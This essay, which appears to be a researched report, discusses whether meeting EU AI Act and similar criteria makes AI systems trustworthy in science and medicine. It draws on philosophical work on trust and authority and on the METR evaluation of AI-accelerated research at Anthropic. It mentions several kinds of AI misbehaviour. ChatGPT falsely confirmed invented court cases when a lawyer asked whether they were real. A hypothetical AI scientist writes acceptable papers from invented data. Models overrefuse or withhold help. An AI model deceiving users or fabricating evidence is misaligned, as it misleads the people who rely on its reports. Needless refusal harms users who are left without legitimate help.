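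If the company adapts another developer's system for the test, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's Omnibus requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that builds a medical test on a research tool with this exclusion may therefore have to prove the system's safety without any right to the developer's help.

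A test first sold on or after 2 August 2028 must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from the start. If the company lawfully sells the first unit before then, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting them, although the diagnostics law still applies. A significant change to the design would end this exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

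## Does meeting a framework's criteria make a system worthy of trust?

Suppose the company turns the heart-failure laboratory's AI system into a blood test for choosing patients, and the test passes its outside assessment and receives a CE mark. Someone who accepts the compliance argument might then reason like this:

1. The test meets the criteria.
2. So it is reliable for the kinds of patients in its trials.
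3. So it is reliable for the patients at this hospital.
4. So the hospital's doctors may rely on it.
5. So patients, and doctors elsewhere, should defer to its verdict.

Evidence can show whether the test is reliable, both in its trials and at the hospital. But deciding whether doctors may rely on it also requires judging how much risk is acceptable. Whether other people should defer to the test depends on what they know and on who has the right to decide for them.

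### From the certificate to the clinic

How much a pass shows about reliability depends on what someone examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a completed EU questionnaire shows very little, because neither involves an outside check of the system itself. A notified body's review of the blood test's trial data provides much better grounds for trusting the test. The evidence is still the data, and the CE mark is a sign to outsiders that someone competent has reviewed them. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark as a kind of shortcut for judging trustworthiness, with regulators overseeing how providers earn it. Most hospitals need such a shortcut because they cannot repeat the assessment themselves.

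A system that does well in trials can do worse at a hospital whose patients are different. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, give the example of programs that detect skin cancer. Many matched or outperformed human experts in testing, but some turned out to be much worse on dark skin.

Suppose a program is right for 95% of patients with light skin and 75% of patients with dark skin. If 90% of the test patients have light skin, the program would be right for 93% of them overall. At a clinic where 80% of patients have dark skin, it would be right for only 79%.

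Applying the trial results to the hospital requires assuming that the hospital's patients, equipment and staff resemble those in the trials in the ways that matter. The hospital can check this by trying the test on its own patients and monitoring the results.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose the hospital's own trial shows that the blood test misses 5 of every 100 patients who would benefit from the drug. Doctors who would otherwise be guessing may have good reason to use the test, but the trial cannot show whether missing 5 in 100 is acceptable.

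Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and mostly leaves developers to judge what is acceptable. They analysed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and required any remaining risks in high-risk systems to be "acceptable". The final Act keeps that requirement. Developers who use the expert group's checklist must similarly ask whether their system makes an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions" and decide for themselves how many that is.

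Knowing how large a risk is does not give experts a greater right to decide who should bear it. There is a serious case for leaving such decisions to them, since laypeople and politicians may misjudge the harms and benefits of a new technology, and developers usually know their own system better than any official does. But the developer also has a financial interest in the decision. And although a cardiologist can estimate how many patients the test will miss, the patients who might go untreated have at least as much right as she does to say whether that is too many.

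Laux and colleagues are mainly concerned with public services, where citizens often cannot opt out. One of their examples is a Dutch program for predicting welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods, which stopped running after widespread criticism. They also object that certification before sale divides systems too sharply into trustworthy and untrustworthy, since a system needs continuing checks to stay trustworthy. This objection seems a little harsh on the Act, which also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. Their objection about who decides is stronger, because providers assess most Annex III systems themselves.

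A regulator also can't count on certification to win people's trust. Laux and colleagues describe a British requirement for annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. It was meant to make research more trustworthy through openness, but the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Studies also find that people who trust the institutions in charge of a technology tend to accept its risks, but the studies don't establish which attitude causes the other. If trust in regulators leads people to accept the risks, people will have to trust the AI Act before its certificates can reassure them.

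### Is "trustworthy AI" a mistake?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was in the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines, but he rejected their central idea. Zanotti and colleagues quote him as calling trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also accused the project of "ethics washing", in which companies encourage debate about ethics to delay binding rules. The AI Act partly addresses this second objection by setting binding rules, though the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems.

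Brent Mittelstadt argued in a 2019 article that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Medicine also has broad ethical principles, but doctors share the aim of helping patients, have long-established professional norms and tested ways of putting principles into practice, and answer to courts and professional bodies. AI developers had little of this. Two companies could both sincerely accept a principle of fairness and build systems that treat patients very differently. This is a problem for the first statement in the chain, because it may be unclear what would count as meeting a criterion like fairness.

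*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) sets out the conceptual objection in detail and compares three accounts of trust. On the "rational" account, trust is a prediction, usually from past behaviour. Baier's "affective" account adds good will, and the "normative" account adds a commitment that others can blame the trusted person for breaking.

AI systems can satisfy only the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance rather than trust. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nancy Potter, female staff rely on a sexist employer to behave because he fears legal penalties, but they do not trust him.

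Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people responsible for it. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to escape responsibility by blaming the car's autonomy. He argues from what the label implies and does not show that companies have used it to avoid blame. Under the AI Act, providers have the same legal duties whatever they call their products. Still, a scientist who says "I trusted the AI" may well be less likely to ask who should have caught the mistake.

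Ryan's objection weakens the compliance argument less than it may seem to. The steps from the criteria to reliance do not use the word "trust", so the hospital could call its blood test "reliable" throughout without changing the argument. The problem arises when someone goes from "reliable" to "trustworthy" and then to "deserving of deference" without new evidence.

### Trustworthy at what?

The best-known attempt to explain how a machine could be trustworthy is Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023). They complain that frameworks list properties such as safety, fairness and explainability with no explanation of why these were chosen. Even a list that correctly identifies which familiar systems are trustworthy may therefore fail on unusual ones.

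In their view, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its function. A heart has no intentions, but it has the function of pumping blood, so there is a way it ought to work. Artefacts can get functions from two sources:

- A design function comes from what the designers intended.
- An "etiological" function comes from history. It is whatever earlier things of the same kind did that benefited people and helps to explain why such things still exist.

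Suppose a program for diagnosing cancer cannot recognise the simplest tumours because its designers chose to leave them out. It works as they intended, but it is still a poor cancer program, because people keep making such programs to find tumours. Simion and Kelp say that when the function the designers intended conflicts with the function for which people keep making such programs, the second takes priority.

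This account explains why the right criteria vary. A program that scores people's creditworthiness should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their chances. A medical program may not need to explain itself to patients, who might not understand the explanation. *Beyond the algorithm* praises the account for distinguishing trustworthiness from reliability without requiring good will.

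The philosopher J. Adam Carter objected that a system can fulfil its function and still be harmful. The function of YouTube's recommendation program is to keep people watching. If it does this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, it seems to count as perfectly trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account. They could restrict the account to functions that involve representing the world accurately, but then a program that writes useful code could not qualify as trustworthy.

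In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that the program is trustworthy at keeping people watching, which implies nothing about whether it is good. Similarly, someone who promptly carries out murders for his boss may be a trustworthy gang member. Moral rules apply to the people who decide whether and how to use the program.

The reply is consistent, but it takes away much of what the compliance argument needs. If "trustworthy" means only "trustworthy at its function", someone still has to show that the function is worth relying on. On this account, a system's history overrides its designers' intentions in determining its function. Suppose developers keep building AI scientists mainly because their papers get past reviewers. Then a system that reliably wrote acceptable papers from invented data could arguably be trustworthy at its function, even though its designers may have intended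 it to make discoveries.

Kelp and Simion also question the claim that AI systems cannot betray people. In an example they borrow from Katherine Hawley, a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers may predict that he will do it again, but he has no duty to, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he stops. If betrayal requires only that something failed to do what it ought to, a malfunctioning AI system can betray its users, but so can a broken thermometer. The dishonest statistician differs from both because a statistician can answer for the failure.

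### A word for more than accuracy

Zanotti and colleagues defend the term as useful. "Reliable" does not cover requirements in the EU guidelines such as fairness and transparency, so they want to keep "trustworthy" for systems that are reliable and also meet such ethical demands. To avoid Metzinger's objection, they treat trust in AI as a separate notion from trust in people, although both involve a person who is vulnerable, relies on someone or something, and wants some assurance beyond a good record.

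Their example is a person climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie's competence and her moral obligation not to let go on purpose both matter. An AI system has no such obligation, so any comparable assurance has to come from people who design the system carefully, keep checking it and answer for any harm. "Trustworthy AI" can be a useful label for a demanding set of requirements, as long as nobody treats the label as extra evidence that a system meets them.

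### Criteria for sources of knowledge

The general frameworks cover uses of AI ranging from hiring to medical devices. Two papers from 2026 are more relevant to science because they deal specifically with AI as a source of knowledge.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, work at Google DeepMind and Google Research. They propose three requirements:

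- Competence: the agent is accurate in its field, keeps up as facts change, and distinguishes established fact from inference, opinion and speculation.
- Falsifiability: the agent sets out its evidence, tools and reasoning so that others can prove it wrong, and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
- Epistemic virtue: the agent behaves truthfully, admits what it does not know and revises its beliefs when the evidence goes against them.

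They judge virtue by behaviour, so an agent can satisfy this requirement whether or not it has beliefs or feelings.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask the narrower question of when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer. They assume that the system is accurate enough and add three conditions.

The first condition, which they call humility, is that the system makes its limits clear in a way the user can act on, and keeps doing so when the user asks for reassurance. In a 2023 US case, two lawyers filed a document that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. Better warnings in its first answer would not have been enough if it had dropped them when the lawyer asked.

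Users also need access, which means being able to inspect the basis of an answer and challenge it. Citations alone do not provide this. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a test in which three legal research tools gave false or badly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Some answers cited real cases that did not support the claims made, which a lawyer could discover only by reading the cases.

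Their remaining condition is resistance to epistemic injustice, meaning the system should not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In one medical test, AI models gave more complete guidance when the same clinical problem was presented as a doctor's question rather than a patient's. A laboratory could test an AI scientist similarly by raising the same objection to its result, first as a technician and then as a professor.

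Researchers can already measure part of each requirement:

| Requirement | Measurable today | Hard or impossible to measure today |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Accuracy on questions that nobody has answered |
| Falsifiability | Whether the agent changes its answer when the evidence reverses | Whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer |
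| Epistemic virtue | False statements, and how well stated confidence matches accuracy | Whether it would seek the truth in situations unlike the tests |
| Humility | Whether warnings survive follow-up questions | How clear a warning has to be for each kind of user |
| Access | How often users can verify a claim, and how long it takes them | Whether users can challenge answers effectively in everyday work |
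| Resistance to epistemic injustice | Whether answers change when only the user's name or job changes | Whose knowledge the training data leave out |

The main difficulty with falsifiability is that an agent can write a convincing explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. Marchal and colleagues accept that solving this may require much better methods for inspecting a model's internals. In the meantime, a tester could ask the agent which result would change its answer, then supply that result in a fresh run. This would combine their requirement with Zhang and Li's edited datasets. It would show whether the agent keeps to the conditions it stated, though not how it reasoned.

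Marchal and colleagues suggest that once agents know more than people do, evaluators should focus less on whether answers are accurate and more on whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Testability is a good criterion because it leads to new evidence. Plausibility is riskier, since a discovery can seem implausible and a fluent system can make a false claim sound reasonable. Where later experiments can check an answer, their results should count for more than how plausible the reasoning seems.

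Measurements can also be wrong because the judge makes mistakes. The medical test that compared patients with doctors also examined whether models caused harm by withholding help. An AI judge found no such harm in 73% of the answers that a physician had rated as harmful. Developers using only the AI judge would have mistaken many unhelpful refusals for safe answers.

Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a finished measuring instrument. It has no scoring rules, and how much humility or access is enough depends on the setting. A company that claimed to satisfy it today would be reporting its own judgement, much as developers do when they fill in the EU questionnaire.

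### When the criteria conflict

Improving a system on one criterion can make it worse on another. Zanotti and colleagues note that designers of medical AI often have to choose between accuracy and explainability, since the most accurate programs can be the hardest to explain.

Suppose the company could sell either of two versions of its blood test. The opaque version is right for 94% of patients, and doctors cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. The explainable version is right for 90%. Among 1,000 patients, the opaque version makes 60 mistakes and the explainable one makes 100. But if the explanations help doctors correct 50 of those 100 mistakes and lead them to overrule only 5 correct answers, 55 mistakes remain, so the less accurate version would lead to better decisions.

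The opposite could also happen. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people ignored complicated explanations, or relied too much on a system just because it gave an explanation. The company would therefore have to test both versions with working doctors to find out whether there was a trade-off.

Humility can conflict with usefulness. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system Karnatak had worked on that answers questions about development policy from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection had about 50 reports, the system declined to answer 40% to 70% of the time, and users concluded that it was not very capable. Expanding the collection to more than 4,000 reports greatly reduced this conflict. The system then declined less than 10% of the time, and users could see a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing. Companies may also keep a system's data or methods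 secret. Karnatak and colleagues say that nobody should present such systems as trustworthy for high-stakes work unless there is some other way to audit and challenge them.

They also oppose combining the criteria into one score. A system that scores 0.9 for humility, 0.9 for access and 0.3 for resistance to epistemic injustice averages 0.7. It would pass an overall minimum of 0.6 but fail a minimum of 0.6 on each criterion. With separate minimums, a good explanation can't make up for the mistreatment of some users. But someone still has to set the minimums, and that choice can decide which systems pass.

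Marchal and colleagues want the public to help set the criteria, along with experts, educators and community representatives, rather than have AI developers impose them. That makes sense for the blood test, because its mistakes can harm patients. Public involvement would be excessive for a laboratory choosing which protein to test first. If the laboratory risks only its own time and money, it can reasonably accept a less explainable system that nominates better proteins.

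### Why other people may still refuse

Kelp and Simion point out that someone can be trustworthy even when other people ought not to trust them. If a prankster has planted convincing evidence that an honest woman is a liar, people who have seen only that evidence should not trust her. Similarly, a blood test can meet every criterion, yet people who have good reason to doubt it should not defer to its results.

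Laux and colleagues argue that groups that have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust credentials that satisfy everyone else. If earlier medical programs worked badly for patients with dark skin, those patients have a reason to question a CE mark on the next one, even if it works well for them. Separate results for patients like them would address that doubt better than another certificate.

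Patients who accept that a test is accurate may still object to the cut-off score a hospital uses to decide who gets a drug. Choosing that score is a value judgement, like deciding whether a borderline heart scan counts as showing disease, and certifying the test does not give the hospital the right to make that judgement for patients.

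## What gives a scientific judgement authority besides its accuracy?

The patients who object to the hospital's cut-off score are questioning its legitimacy, not the accuracy of the test. The committee that funds projects at the heart-failure laboratory's institute has legitimacy even when it makes mistakes. Suppose an AI system's predictions about which projects will succeed are right 90% of the time, and the committee's only 70%. The performance argument implies that the committee should hand its job to the system. Political philosophers have long argued about whether knowing best entitles someone to be in charge, although they had human experts in mind.

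### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise.

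In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tested the inference from knowing best to having the right to rule by replacing economists with Catholics. If knowing best were enough, the Catholics' right to rule would depend only on whether their doctrine was true, and a powerful enough church could decide that for itself. Estlund proposed that expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. He included many people who may be mistaken, but excluded the "crazy or vicious".

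An AI system might do better on this test than economists. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's view, his argument depends partly on the lack of agreement among qualified people about who the experts are. If an independent body published 1,000 of the system's predictions next to the outcomes, reasonable people would find its superiority hard to deny.

The institute's researchers could still doubt that the system was superior at the right thing. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion when he compared educated people with everyone else. Estlund replied that people could reasonably suspect some further bias that nobody yet knew to look for. They could suspect the same of an AI system whose developer has checked it for every known bias. The researchers may also disagree about whether a successful project is one that produces a drug, a much-cited paper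 or a better understanding of the heart.

Estlund thinks accuracy still matters, and he uses the jury as his model. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner just because he disagrees with the verdict, even if he is right. But nobody would owe a verdict this respect if juries decided at random, so part of its force comes from the way trials sift evidence. On this view, which Estlund calls epistemic proceduralism, a decision can bind people even when it is wrong and a more accurate procedure exists. The committee's 70% accuracy may therefore be enough to give its judgement authority.

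Some research funders use chance for part of the decision. Since 2022 the British Academy has awarded some of its small grants by drawing lots among applications that reviewers have already judged good enough. The draw doesn't identify the better applications, but the losers still have reason to accept the result because the rules were public and everyone in the draw had the same chance.

The institute could give an AI system authority in a similar way. Its members might vote to let the system award small grants, under published rules and with a right of appeal. Estlund would not object in principle, since he insists in *On Bosses* (2006), a later post in the debate, that bosses can be legitimate. But researchers would then be obliged to accept the system's decisions because of the vote and the rules, and the 90% record would only be a good reason for voting that way.

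*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on Caplan's blog, presents a reply by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that one can oppose incompetent rule without claiming that expertise entitles anyone to power. A defendant may object to a jury that ignored the evidence without proposing a wiser one. In the same way, a committee that refused even to look at a much better forecast might lose its claim on researchers' obedience. This is a serious challenge to committees, but it doesn't give the AI system the authority that a committee loses.

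### Authority as a service

Raz, whose investor does better by always following her adviser, is more favourable to the expert. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that authorities are legitimate when they serve the people they direct. *The Service Conception* sets out two of his conditions:

- The normal justification thesis: a person would act more in line with the reasons she already has by following the authority than by not following it.
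- The independence condition: on this matter, it is better to get those reasons right than to decide for oneself.

A researcher who simply wants to study the protein most likely to cause the disease could meet both conditions by following an accurate AI system. A patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one probably would not meet the second by doing so, because it matters that she makes the choice herself.

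Raz's view implies that the system may have authority over some researchers before anyone appoints it, whereas Estlund's implies that accuracy alone gives it none. But authority of Raz's kind can vary from person to person. He accepts in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even if most other people are. An AI system could likewise have authority over a novice and none over a specialist who knows more than it does. An institute could hardly run a budget if its decisions bound only its less knowledgeable staff.

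People's existing reasons can also lead them away from the most accurate recommendation. Suppose the system gives its first-choice protein a 50% chance of leading to a drug and its second choice 30%, and the two chances are independent. If two laboratories both work on the first protein, and succeed or fail together, patients have a 50% chance of getting a drug. If one laboratory works on the second protein instead, the chance rises to 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%. That laboratory therefore has a good reason not to work on the system's first choice, even if it accepts all the system's estimates.

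When work is divided between two laboratories, someone has to decide the division and both laboratories have to accept it. A funder can do this because both depend on its money and recognise its rules, but an AI system that only one of them consults cannot, even if it is accurate.

Critics doubt that Raz's conditions are the right test for shared institutions. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. In the case of the institute's committee, for example, a researcher might do more good by secretly moving her grant to a better project, but she would wrong the colleagues who had accepted the same rules and lost.

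Another difficulty is that people have to identify the expert. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that experts' authority has to compensate for something other people cannot do well themselves. If people find it as hard to pick a reliable expert as to answer the question, following one does not help them. People with different evidence may also have reason to follow different experts, so no single expert has authority over them all. Independent tests of AI systems would ease this problem, but only if the tests were public.

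### Equally accurate systems, opposite verdicts

Even people who agreed to follow the most accurate system would have to decide how sure it must be before it gives a verdict. Suppose a system estimates the probability p that a chemical is toxic. Declaring the chemical toxic risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of restricting something harmless. Declaring it safe risks a missed hazard, with an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal at the threshold

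p = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and above it, declaring the chemical toxic does less harm on average. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed hazard costs 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. With the costs reversed it is 90%. A chemical with a 30% chance of being toxic is therefore toxic by one standard and safe by the other, and nobody has made a scientific mistake.

Suppose three systems assess the same 200 chemicals. All three correctly estimate that 100 of them each have a 30% chance of being toxic and the other 100 each have a 70% chance, and exactly 30 chemicals in the first group and 70 in the second turn out to be toxic. The systems differ only in their thresholds.

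| Threshold | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Missed hazards | Total cost if a missed hazard is nine times worse | Total cost if a false alarm is nine times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 140 | 30 | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 100 |

The systems with thresholds of 10% and 90% are equally accurate, yet they disagree about every chemical. The system with the 50% threshold is right most often, but for people who think a missed hazard is nine times worse than a false alarm, it does three times as much harm as the cautious system with the 10% threshold. Ranking systems by their share of correct verdicts assumes that missed hazards and false alarms are equally bad.

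The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's solution, proposed in 1956, was for scientists to report probabilities and leave the verdicts to others. Reporting probabilities is good practice for AI systems too, since a regulator that receives the estimate of 30% instead of the word "safe" can set its own threshold. But it does not keep values out of the science, because researchers face the same trade-off long before they calculate a final number, as Heather Douglas points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000).

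One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and reached different counts of the animals with tumours. As with borderline heart scans, someone has to decide how to count the borderline slides, and counting them as healthy lowers any probability that a regulator later receives. An AI scientist makes many such choices when it cleans data and picks a model.

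Torsten Wilholt argues that research communities adopt conventions, such as a standard level of statistical significance, that roughly fix how researchers trade false positives against false negatives. Colleagues can then rely on a result without knowing its author's values. *Bias and Values in Scientific Research* (2009) discusses industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like the hormone oestrogen. Some of these studies used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made them much less likely to detect harm. Wilholt counts this as bias because the researchers broke a shared standard in favour of the result they preferred.

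An AI scientist could make a similar choice of animal or model without anybody intending it. A person still has to defend that choice to the manufacturer that loses a product or to the workers exposed to the product. The regulator can answer for the threshold only if the developer and the scientists who ran the system disclose the earlier choices that shaped the estimate.

### Criticism that can change the result

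Helen Longino, in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), bases the authority of science on how a community handles criticism. No scientist can notice all her own assumptions, so others need to be able to challenge them. Longino sets four conditions:

- Venues: there are recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and the community values criticism about as much as original research.
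- Uptake: beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating the critics is not enough.
- Public standards: critics and defenders share some standards that both can appeal to.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: arguments count whoever makes them, and nobody wins through power or status. The equality is "tempered" because people can earn more credence on a subject by knowing more about it.

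An AI system can take part in some of this. It can criticise papers, apply a published standard and give a technician's objection the same hearing as a professor's. It does worse on uptake. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly answered reviewers by adding caveats, and one user's correction doesn't normally change the model for the next user. A single system also can't provide a venue for criticism, because somebody else has to decide where objections go and who must respond.

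A developer could meet more of the conditions by running a public register of reported errors, stating which reports led to changes, and publishing the standards it uses to judge new versions. Equality would be harder to achieve because the developer owns the system, chooses who gets access and can overrule any critic.

Longino's conditions describe a whole community, so no journal can meet them by itself, but journals come closest because they already have review criteria, letters, corrections and retractions. A journal that published hundreds of AI-written studies a week could formally meet the first condition by having a letters page but fail the second, because too few critics would have time to read the studies and understand them well enough to challenge them.

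### When a program has power over people

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher extends Estlund's worry about rule by experts to algorithms. "Algocracy" is his term for systems in which algorithms constrain or make decisions that affect the public. People accept public decisions partly because they can take part in the procedure and understand it. An opaque algorithm can deprive them of both, even if its decisions are better than those of officials. Danaher considers resisting such systems and adapting to them, but is not confident that either would work.

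The philosopher Seth Lazar separates three questions about power: what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that showing a decision to be permissible answers only the first.

Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives an example of the third. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google decided how contact-tracing apps could work on their phones, and so how to balance privacy against public health. He argues that even if they got the balance right, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

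Suppose a research funder uses an accurate AI system to reject 400 of 500 applications. An applicant might concede that hers was among the weakest but still object that she can't tell whether the system followed the criteria in the call for proposals, and that nobody with the power to change the procedure approved its use. Making the system more accurate would not answer either objection.

The first complaint rests on what philosophers call a publicity requirement, that people subject to power should be able to find out how others exercise it over them. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet this requirement, because they are "deeply, fundamentally inscrutable". He also asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to build such systems. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) likewise treats opacity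 as an obstacle to legitimacy. Among other remedies, it proposes special AI courts and involving the public in writing the principles that govern AI models.

Lazar defends demanding more explanation from machines than from doctors, arguing that patients in a well-run health system have good reasons to trust doctors without an explanation of every decision, partly because their doctors' interests match their own. A rejected applicant has less reason to assume that a funder's software serves the applicant's interests.

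Another objection is that few AI systems have enough power to justify such strict demands, and this holds for much of science. A laboratory that uses AI to choose which protein to study exercises no power over outsiders, so it doesn't owe them an explanation of the choice unless it wants them to believe the result.

### Evidence that only one side can see

Publicity became a practical problem in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers from 12 August to 29 October. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text.

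Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that pace would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these fitted the data about equally well. So their judgement that the true figure was near two also depended on other evidence.

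METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Although the redactions did not make the estimate less accurate, they left outside scientists unable to check how METR had weighed the evidence. Those scientists have to defer to METR or suspend judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned against this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can also tell which evaluators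 are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

Anthropic had argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions rather than making everything public. It said the METR redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because faster development everywhere could increase the risks METR exists to assess. But Anthropic also profits from keeping its methods from competitors, and it decided what to remove.

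Some evidence suggests that METR did not simply adopt Anthropic's view. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Working from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

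A committee of British MPs then asked for the full text. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

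Giving MPs confidential access would put the evidence before people whom voters can remove and who do not depend on Anthropic for access. But it would not let scientists check METR's analysis, and few MPs could check it themselves. A second team of independent scientists with the same access would be a better check on the estimate. Neither arrangement would give the public the evidence, so most people would still be deferring to others' judgement, though with better reason.

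### Committees have to earn it too

Someone who favours AI can fairly reply that human institutions often fail these tests. The Royal Society elected no women as fellows until 1945. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. It did not fully retract the paper until 2010, six years after the journalist Brian Deer exposed an undisclosed conflict of interest. Funding committees commonly meet in private and judge their members' rivals, while an AI agent at least leaves a log of what it did.

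These failures harm accuracy as well as legitimacy. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists objected that researchers designed drug trials without listening to patients. Some trials barred participants from taking other medicines they needed, so participants broke the rules or shared their pills, which spoiled the data. Many scientists at first dismissed the activists as unqualified, but the activists taught themselves the science and in the early 1990s gained seats on committees that planned government-funded trials. The sociologist Steven Epstein tells this history in *Impure Science* (1996). In Longino's terms, the researchers had ignored useful criticism because of who made it.

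An AI system should therefore be compared fairly with the committee that actually exists. If the institute's committee keeps no records, gives no reasons and funds its members' friends, researchers have little reason to accept its decisions. A procedure built around an AI system could be more legitimate, provided that the institute published the criteria, gave applicants reasons they could test, and sent appeals to people who could overturn decisions. The committee could keep its role by adopting the same rules. If it refuses, its members lose their claim to decide, but the researchers still have to agree on a replacement, even when one candidate is an AI system that is right 90% of the time.

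## What happens when AI systems audit and review published research?

Longino's account of science depends on critics who find other people's mistakes. There have never been enough critics, because checking someone else's study can take weeks and does little for a career. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, point out that the data and code researchers publish with their papers vary widely in structure, software and documentation, so even rerunning an analysis takes a lot of work. AI agents can now do much of this work. In the autumn of 2026, people used them to audit hundreds or thousands of papers at a time, and readers had to decide how far to trust the results.

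### Two economists and 138 papers

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman study inequality and tax evasion, and supporters of wealth taxes often cite their research. In October 2026 a website with no named author, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, listed 2,035 problems, about 15 per paper, in 138 papers that one or both of them wrote, often with other economists. The site describes 147 of the problems as serious enough to change a headline number.

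Two AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, audited each paper separately. According to the site, they recalculated the main results from the authors' files, checked that cited sources supported the claims, and probed the assumptions. A third agent, the adjudicator, tried to refute each problem they reported, discarded those it refuted, and graded the rest. It also looked for problems both auditors had missed. The site doesn't mention any attempt to refute the problems the adjudicator added.

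The economist Tyler Cowen publicised the site on 28 October and thanked an anonymous reader for the work. His blog post, also called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (2026), introduces the figures with "AI issues its judgment" and calls for "a radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments that rest on it. Cowen called the audit thorough but did not mention checking any of the findings himself.

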